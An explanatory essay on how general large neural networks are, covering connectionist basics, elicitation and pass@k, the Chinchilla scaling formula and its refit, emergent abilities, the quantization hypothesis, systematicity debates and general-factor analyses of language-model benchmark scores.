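# How general large neural networks are, and how much depends on eliciting their abilities

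## Background on networks, scale and elicitation

Connectionism is an approach to artificial intelligence, and to the study of the mind, that uses networks of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A network's behaviour comes from these connection strengths, which a learning procedure adjusts over many examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are connectionist systems, and they have grown much larger since 2020. Researchers disagree about how general they are, meaning whether making them larger yields abilities that match or exceed human ones on most kinds of task or only on some. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because a model's test score depends on how the testers pose the task, how long they let the model work and what tools they give it.

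### Units, weights and text prediction

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the strength (the *weight*) of the connection between them, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the sum, such as one that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. In symbols, unit j computes a_j = f(Σ w_ij a_i), where w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit i. If a weight is negative, activity in one unit reduces activity in the next. Signals enter at input units, pass through layers of "hidden" units and come out at output units. Since all units do much the same calculation, what the network does depends mainly on its weights.

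The usual method for finding good weights is backpropagation, which starts from random weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex. The input units carry the brightness of each pixel, and two output units stand for "male" and "female". For each photograph, the procedure compares the output with the right answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After many rounds, the network may sort its training photographs correctly and, if the training went well, new photographs too.

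A language model learns in the same way, except that the correct answers come from the text itself. Engineers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. Nobody has to label anything, so almost any text can be used for training. To write, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

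A network with only this training is a *base model*. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions or following instructions. Developers have three main ways of getting it to perform tasks.

Prompting changes only a network's input. The weights stay the same, so the prompt's effects don't carry over when another user starts a new session.

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured how much this can improve performance by giving models one try at each of 164 short programming problems they had written. A general language model with 12 billion weights solved none of them. After fine-tuning on public Python code, a model of the same size solved 28.8%, and further fine-tuning on correct, self-contained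 functions raised this to 37.7%.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it needs no example answers to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use human ratings to make a model helpful and polite. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, they can reward correctness directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

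### From single tasks to prompts

The connectionists of the 1980s built each network for a single task. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one to produce the past tense of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs it hadn't seen. During training it made errors like "broked", much as children do. NETtalk, from 1987, learned to pronounce written English, producing noise at first and then something like babbling. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a tiny network to predict the next word, as today's language models do, in sentences from a 23-word vocabulary. It learned to make verbs agree with their subjects even when other clauses came between them.

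The critics Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that the past-tense network did badly on some unfamiliar regular verbs, and they took this as a sign that networks associate patterns without learning rules. Gary Marcus later made a similar criticism of Elman's network, which could not apply its grammar to new words.

By the 2010s networks were far larger and, at some tasks, better than any human. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game without human examples. But *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

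GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was by contrast the best in the world at very little but passable at a great many things. It had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. According to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, training it took only about twice the estimated computation used for AlphaGo Zero, so computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference in range. Predicting web text requires a much wider range of abilities than playing Go, including arithmetic, translation and knowledge of trivia.

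GPT-3 surprised people most by taking on new tasks without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a prompt containing an instruction, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit (typically 10 to 100), and let it continue the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the weights are the same in every column.

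| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 got two words in three right on the symbol task when given enough examples, but a tester who gave it only an instruction would have concluded that it could not do the task. From then on, the range of tasks a network could do depended partly on how people prompted it.

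In the other rows, examples did not always help. They did not improve performance on reversed words. A single example made performance on LAMBADA slightly worse, which Brown and colleagues suggest may be because the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. The many-example format also lowered their smallest model's accuracy on LAMBADA by almost 20%, while it raised the largest model's. In general, larger models benefited more from examples. They leave open whether GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt or recognised one it had practised in training. For the word puzzles they lean towards learning, since such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur much on the web, but they could not confirm it.

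GPT-3 had largely the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than a hundred times the size. Its success therefore renewed support for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making simple networks larger and training them on more data with more compute is enough to produce general intelligence.

### Level and breadth

AlphaGo and GPT-3 show that "superhuman across a broad range of tasks" makes two claims, one about the level a system reaches and one about the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) explicitly separates the two for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable as a person at most tasks. On its scale, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile,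 an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each rating applies either to a narrow task or to a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Breadth can be measured only at a given level of performance. Let B(L) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches level L. As L rises, B cannot rise and may fall steeply. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as competent at short essays and simple coding but no better than "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, at most other tasks. A model can be superhuman at many tasks and still fall below the human median on some that people find easy. Such an uneven profile is usually called *jagged*.

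The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Knowing the rules of Go is nearly enough to beat half of all educated adults, but beating half of Go players takes real skill. The standard can also be set well above the best individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets such a standard for superintelligence, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

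Breadth is equally open to disagreement. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel find a choice between "narrow" and "general" too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and profile a system across all ten. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise requires both versatility and proficiency, and it tests human abilities separately because a system that lacks one may still pass a broad task by compensating for it. A system with a very poor memory might still qualify as general under a rule of "most tasks", but a profile across ten faculties would show the weakness.

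On either approach, one of the two claims can be true for a long time while the other is false. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They expect that the first system to match the median person across the full range of tasks will already be far better than that person at many of them.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

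Brown and colleagues use the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" to show how unclear a plain instruction can be. Suppose someone sends this request to an archivist at a sports museum, who returns two lines, the current men's and women's records. The person wanted every record since the event began, with dates and venues, and would give the table 2 out of 10.

Those two lines are the archivist's *performance*, or what they produced on one occasion under particular conditions. The archivist's *capability* is what they could produce under suitable conditions, which here includes the full historical table. *Elicitation* is whatever the asker does to draw out that capability, such as naming the columns, sending a sample row or allowing an afternoon for the work. If the better request would have earned 9 marks instead of 2, the *elicitation gap* is the difference, 7.

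There are more techniques for eliciting abilities from language models. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, covers prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and picking the best of several answers. It also covers *scaffolds*, software that leads a model through repeated rounds of work. Elicitation in the broad sense also includes further training.

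The line between eliciting an ability and adding one is unclear. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, aims in its guidelines for a score that reflects what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", but that score depends heavily on what counts as plausible. Few people would say that fine-tuning a model on 100 billion tokens of code only elicits an ability it already had. Tools raise the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their tools, but concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

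A test score should be reported with the conditions of the test. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about capability that leaves them out is only a claim about a test set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that a developer's own result is a lower bound, since outsiders with better software, more computing power or better hunches may get better results from the same model. How much a failure proves about capability is disputed.

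Trying again is the simplest form of elicitation, and its effect has a formula. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With k = 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Testers who made one attempt and testers who made a thousand could both measure correctly and still report opposite results about the same model.

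The formula holds for a single problem, but not when p is the average over a whole test. Codex, the code model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, solved 28.8% of their problems on the first try. With p = 0.288 and k = 100, the formula gives almost 100%, but Codex solved only 70.2% of the problems within 100 attempts. The problems differed in difficulty, and for some of them p was so close to zero that 100 attempts were not enough.

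Even for a single problem, researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low an answer on average. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making n attempts, counting the c that succeed and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, this gives 50%, while the simpler formula gives 39%.

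A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right. The version of Codex with the extra round of training produced at least one working program in a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the experimenters instead picked one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, that program worked for 44.5% of them.

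### The strongest systems in December 2026

The leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared in late November. They are descendants of GPT-3 with a great deal of further training, and they work as agents that write and run programs, search the web and keep at a task for hours. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recommends that model for difficult, complex or long jobs but sees little advantage in it for everyday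 ones. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, as calling it "jagged AGI". Models still fall short on some ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for its employees.

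## Theory of why larger networks might become broadly capable

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known explanation of why GPT-3 gained such a wide range of abilities from predicting text, which is that the text itself was so varied.

### From prediction to general procedures

People write down sums, recipes, court judgments and family quarrels, so a program that has to predict all this text faces a very large collection of problems. It solves the easy ones first. Branwen measures progress in bits per character, which is the same kind of error as before, but calculated with base-2 logarithms and per character. A program that guesses blindly scores 8. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers the score to about 5, learning spelling and common words lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At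 about 2, the program's sentences start to make sense.

After that the gains are tiny. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the mistake, but only one letter is wrong. Always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers a network's prediction error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago lowers it by even less. Branwen uses an estimate that people's error on the same task is roughly 0.7 bits per character, and he puts the networks' error more than 0.4 bits higher. In his view that small gap contains most of what people mean by intelligence, such as common sense about causes or the ability to follow who is scheming against whom at a dinner.

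A network might narrow the gap by memorising sums, which at first takes less space than learning a general method. Branwen guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit ones, while the rule for carrying a digit stays the same. Once the training text contains enough different sums, a memorised table either becomes enormous or gives wrong answers, and the general method predicts more text with fewer weights. Since training strengthens whatever lowers the error, the network eventually switches to the general method, perhaps suddenly.

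Branwen then applies the same reasoning to tasks as a whole. Web text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning a procedure for working out a new task from a few examples is more efficient than learning each task separately. That would explain why GPT-3 could use worked examples in its prompt. On this account, GPT-2 was too small or had too little training to learn such a procedure.

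The argument is much stronger as an account of what a perfect predictor would need than as a prediction of what a network will actually learn in training. Branwen admits that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick. There might not be enough of the necessary text, or a network might use all its capacity on facts and surface patterns. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles could be overcome in practice.

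The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* questioned a more specific step in the argument, that useful abilities would arrive after an affordable increase in size. nost accepted that the error would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text, and that perfect prediction would take a large share of all human abilities. But the useful abilities might all depend on the last reduction in error, which could be too small for an ordinary test set to detect. nost expected larger models to do more reliably what small ones already did, with little progress in abstract reasoning.

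That forecast looks wrong now that AI systems produce new mathematical proofs. But their success isn't a clean test of Branwen's argument, because today's systems have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of text prediction. Branwen's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the scaling view broadly correct but too general to explain several anomalies in current networks.

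### The weak version and its formula

Two claims run together in all this, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate them. On the *weak* version of the scaling hypothesis, a network's error on new text falls along a power law as training compute grows. On the *strong* version, new abilities keep appearing as the error falls. (Branwen uses the same words differently. For him the "weak" hypothesis is the view, which he attributes to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind before scaling it up.)

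In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With an exponent of −0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in compute halves the error. The formula that researchers use most comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

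L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the average error per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. A/N^a is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these extra errors, while the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

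Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A model would have an error of 1.94 if it gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% every time. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have an error of 1.85, so by these figures Chinchilla was limited more by its amount of training text than by its number of weights.

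Earlier models were trained on even less text for their size. DeepMind's Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. OpenAI had recommended this kind of model in a 2020 scaling study, advising that with ten times the compute, the network should be 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion.

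Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again, and found that the original constants were inaccurate. The table applies the original and refitted constants to Chinchilla.

| Fit | E | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
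| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. DeepMind also made the result less accurate by rounding the fitted value of b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the penalty for limited training by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per weight, but Chinchilla had 20, and both the new fit and DeepMind's two other methods support roughly that number.

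The first column matters most for judging how much further scaling could reduce the error. The two fits differ by only 0.03 on Chinchilla's total error, but the part that more weights and text could remove is 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other. No one can observe E directly, so it has to be estimated by curve-fitting.

Fitting the Chinchilla formula to models that have already been trained is easier than using it to forecast the error of larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that its forecasts from smaller models are not very accurate, and that they get worse as the difference in compute grows. The advice to increase weights and text together depends much less on the formula's accuracy. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per weight is nearly constant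 as long as a and b are nearly equal.

### What a lower error buys

Even where the error falls as the scaling laws predict, each reduction takes a large increase in compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses graphs from OpenAI's 2020 study, where halving the error from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy means one divided by the error, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, since 2^20 is about a million. Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level each year, but Ord argues that this doesn't change how steeply the compute required rises with accuracy.

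Ord's measure of accuracy seems too strict once a model gets near E. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's error of 1.97 if 1.82 of it is unavoidable. It seems fairer to consider how much compute it would take to halve the avoidable part. With the refitted constants, that takes seven times as many weights and seven times as much text, so about 49 times the compute, and the total error drops from 1.97 to about 1.90. That is still a lot of compute for a reduction of less than 0.08. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the model can then do that it couldn't do before, which the formula doesn't measure. Ord acknowledges that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its error falls.

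Chinchilla and Gopher show that the connection between error and ability is loose. The formula puts their errors only about 0.06 apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. In conceptual physics it scored 67.2% to Gopher's 49.4%, but in college mathematics it scored 32.0% to Gopher's 37.0%. Some of the drops may be due to chance, because several of the subject tests are short. Still, nobody could have predicted the gain in physics, or its size, from the values of N and D.

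L is an average over all the tokens in a body of text, and most tokens are routine. A network can lower L by getting slightly better at celebrity news or a lot better at geometry. Two networks with the same L can therefore have different abilities, and a developer can improve a model's mathematics by raising the share of mathematics in the training text, without changing N or D. This loose relationship between error and ability is one reason we can infer so little about the strong hypothesis from the weak one.

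### Whether the strong version can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak version is falsifiable. Its claim is that error on new text follows a power law, and a curve that went flat would refute that. They also find this version uninteresting on its own, since hardly anybody would care about the curves if they were unrelated to ability. The strong version, as they understand it, is that new abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. Its supporters never have to name an ability in advance, so no result can count against it.

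They are right about the loosest form of the claim. No number of failures could refute the prediction that some new ability will appear at some larger size. But the strong hypothesis doesn't have to be that vague. Suppose a developer lists a hundred tasks that its best model fails and predicts that a model with ten times the training compute will pass at least twenty of them. That prediction could easily be false, even though it doesn't specify which twenty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin in fact recommend that researchers register their predictions before running experiments, which would be pointless if the hypothesis could never yield any.

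Their worry about measurement is harder to answer. Different tests of whether apes understand what others know tend to give consistent results, and evolution offers a reason to expect apes to have this ability. Researchers have no comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, or of whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model. Whether models' scores on different tests rise together is a separate statistical question.

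The weak version is also harder to refute than they suggest. A flat curve would refute a power law that falls towards zero, but the Chinchilla formula predicts that the curve will flatten as L approaches E. If it flattened early, a defender could fit a higher E. The real test is to predict the error of a larger model before training it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports that the formula does poorly on this test. The general downward trend has held up much better than this equation.

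### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

The idea that abilities appear suddenly owes much to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected tasks, such as understanding figures of speech, on which small models scored near chance and large ones did far better. If such jumps are real and nobody can foresee them, a developer cannot tell from a small model what a large one will do.

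In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer earns a mark. The chance of a mark is then p^10.

| Accuracy on each step (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p^10) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
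| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but the score stays close to zero until p reaches about 0.7 and then rises sharply. On a test with 200 such problems, a model with p = 0.5 would most likely solve none of them, and the testers would conclude that it lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT models doing arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also made image-processing networks appear to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

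This weakens the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, since a researcher who measures p in small models can estimate in advance when whole answers will start to be correct. The jumps still matter, because a person who needs the answer to a long sum can't use one with only nine of its ten digits correct. For that person, the ability arrives between p = 0.8 and p = 0.99. The calculation leaves out models that notice and correct their own mistakes, and it assumes that p itself rises smoothly.

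For some tasks, p may not rise smoothly. At first, nost wrote that language models almost never improve in jumps, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the one known exception, but then added a correction. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks on which performance rose smoothly and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion weights. These four examples were picked for a presentation, so they can't show how common each pattern is. The wording of a prompt can also change how performance rises with size.

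### Smooth curves made of separate skills

Schaeffer and colleagues explain sudden jumps by gradual improvement underneath. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the reverse, that sudden jumps underlie gradual improvement. On this hypothesis, a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks. One piece might be the rule for closing a bracket and another the capital of Peru. The network learns the pieces in order of how often they help it predict text.

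A simple case shows how this produces a smooth curve. Suppose the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors when it needs any of the others, whose frequencies add up to about 1/n in arbitrary units. The remaining error is therefore about 0.1 with 10 skills, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. This is a power law, even though no single skill improved gradually. In general, if the frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+c), the remaining error falls as 1/n^c.

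If this is right, the slow decline in error understates how much a network is learning. With c = 0.35, which is close to the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found, halving the avoidable error takes about seven times as many skills. If each skill takes up a similar number of weights, a network seven times larger has room for them, so the number of skills grows in proportion to network size even though the error falls slowly. The return that Ord considers poor could therefore be good in terms of breadth. But each new skill is rarer than the one before, and skills that seldom help to predict web text may range from knowing a theorem to knowing the name of a minor footballer.

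The evidence for quanta is suggestive at best. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets they had built from separate small tasks, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that language has the same structure. For real language models, they grouped tokens by their gradients, which measure how each token's error would shift the weights during training. Tokens that shift the weights in the same direction probably draw on the same skill, so the groups give a rough catalogue of what a model has learned.

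In a rival explanation, which needs no separate skills, all texts lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, and a network covers the surface with patches, one for each small group of weights. Halving the distance between patches takes 2^d times as many patches, or 1,024 times as many when d = 10. The error again falls as a power law, and it falls more slowly when d is larger. If this is right, a larger network represents the same surface in finer detail everywhere and never acquires anything distinctly new. The theory in *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* covers both cases. Using the mathematics of how clusters join up in a porous material, it finds that a natural dataset consists either of one dominant surface or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

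Both accounts produce the same curve for total error. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the error on each narrow kind of text separately and see whether it falls in steps or gradually.

### Combining skills

A network with many skills may still be unable to combine them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this objection to connectionism in 1988. They pointed out that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind combines symbols according to rules, because the same symbols and the same rule produce both sentences. But a connectionist network could have weights that handle one sentence and fail on the other. If a designer found weights that handled both, they argued, the network would just be one way of building a symbol system, as a computer chip is one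 way of running a program.

Their point was about what a network's design guarantees, so a single network that behaves systematically does not answer it. A network that learns to be systematic comes closer to an answer. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported one in *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They taught people a made-up language in which words stood for coloured dots or for operations on them. Someone who knows that "dax" is a red dot, "dax fep" three red dots and "lug" a blue dot should be able to work out that "lug fep" is three blue dots. People answered exactly right about 80% of the time. A small standard network did about as well after training on a long series of other made-up languages, each with its own word meanings.

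The network succeeded because of its practice exercises, which Lake and Baroni designed so that each one required it to recombine familiar parts. Ordinary text may not require this, though Branwen would probably reply that the web contains plenty of similar exercises. Even with this practice, the network got everything wrong on standard tests that required longer outputs than it had practised, or certain new sentence structures.

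Later evidence is mixed. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. This is very close to the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn described. But models can usually reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the fault seems to lie in how training stores facts rather than in an inability to handle the relation. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that larger networks with more data learn to combine familiar parts in new ways if the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations.

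So the objection is still right that nothing guarantees networks will behave systematically, but it is much less convincing as a prediction that they won't. Whether they do seems to depend on the training data, and no one knows how many of the possible combinations a web-sized body of text covers.

### Predictions about breadth

Training measures a language model's error as −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right token. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore reduces the error by 0.69, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 1. From this, nost concluded that a language model will become passable at everything it meets before it becomes excellent at anything, because the largest gains lie where it is worst. GPT-3 fits this description well. Under the quanta hypothesis, models also learn common skills before rare ones.

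Both ideas tie breadth to the training text. They predict that networks will be broadly capable at whatever people often write about and weak at things people rarely put into words, even if people find those things easy. This is one possible explanation for a jagged profile of abilities. It also means that the order in which networks learn skills differs from how hard people find them, because a theory that ranks skills by their frequency in text doesn't take human difficulty into account.

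None of these theories establishes where human level lies. Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character comes from people guessing the next letter of a text, which is not useful work in itself, and a model could reach it and still fall short of a competent accountant. The formulas also cover only text prediction, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may make a model far better at mathematics and programming without a matching change in L(N, D). Researchers have to test a model on the tasks themselves and compare its results with people's to find out how many it can do as well as an average adult or an expert.

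## Statistical studies of whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. Researchers have since applied his method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) as a mental test. If models that are better at algebra are usually better at law and at reading stories, it may make sense to speak of one general ability that some models have more of than others.

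### From correlations to a general factor

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher computes a correlation for each pair of benchmarks. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no such relationship, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The researcher then rescales the columns so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most across models. If all the weights are positive, this sum is a *general factor*. Its strength is the share of the total variance it accounts for.

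Suppose there are five benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.68. The total variance is 5. Since the benchmarks are interchangeable, the best sum weights them all equally, and its variance is 1 + 4 × 0.68 = 3.72. Its share of the total is

(1 + 4 × 0.68)/5 = 0.744,

or about 74%. Four further dimensions, which describe how models differ apart from their general level, carry 6.4% each. For n benchmarks that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, this is 1/n, so a factor that carries 25% of the variance on four benchmarks means nothing.

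This method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variance in each test that no other test shares, such as the effect of a confusing question format. It therefore tends to give lower percentages for the same data.

### Samples and results

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were near-copies of one another, so they cut the list to 591. They picked 12 tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, history, medicine and common sense. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. (Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73 would give 75% by the formula above. The reported figure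 is lower at least partly because it comes from factor analysis.)

The pattern is weaker in people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, with *g* accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance. Some of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests contain less random error, which raises the correlations. The average correlation was 0.63 on the six shortest tests. The models' tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence battery. For instance, they included no spatial puzzles. But people's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so Ilić and Gignac doubt that the similarity of the tests fully explains the difference.

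Ilić and Gignac may underrate it. Nine of their 12 tests are parts of a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The correlations also don't follow subject matter very closely. The lowest, 0.35, is between two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, while a test of law and ethics correlates at 0.98 with a test of medicine. Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities beneath the general one, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model did not fit the data. Besides the general ability, they found only one weaker factor, which combined reading and specialist knowledge.

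Models can show a strong general factor and still be much worse at some tasks than others. The 591 models averaged 74% on Winogrande, where they choose between two ways of completing a sentence, and 18% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Yet the two scores correlate at 0.69, because a correlation depends on how the models score relative to each other, not on their average score. Analyses of this kind therefore can't detect a weakness that all the models share.

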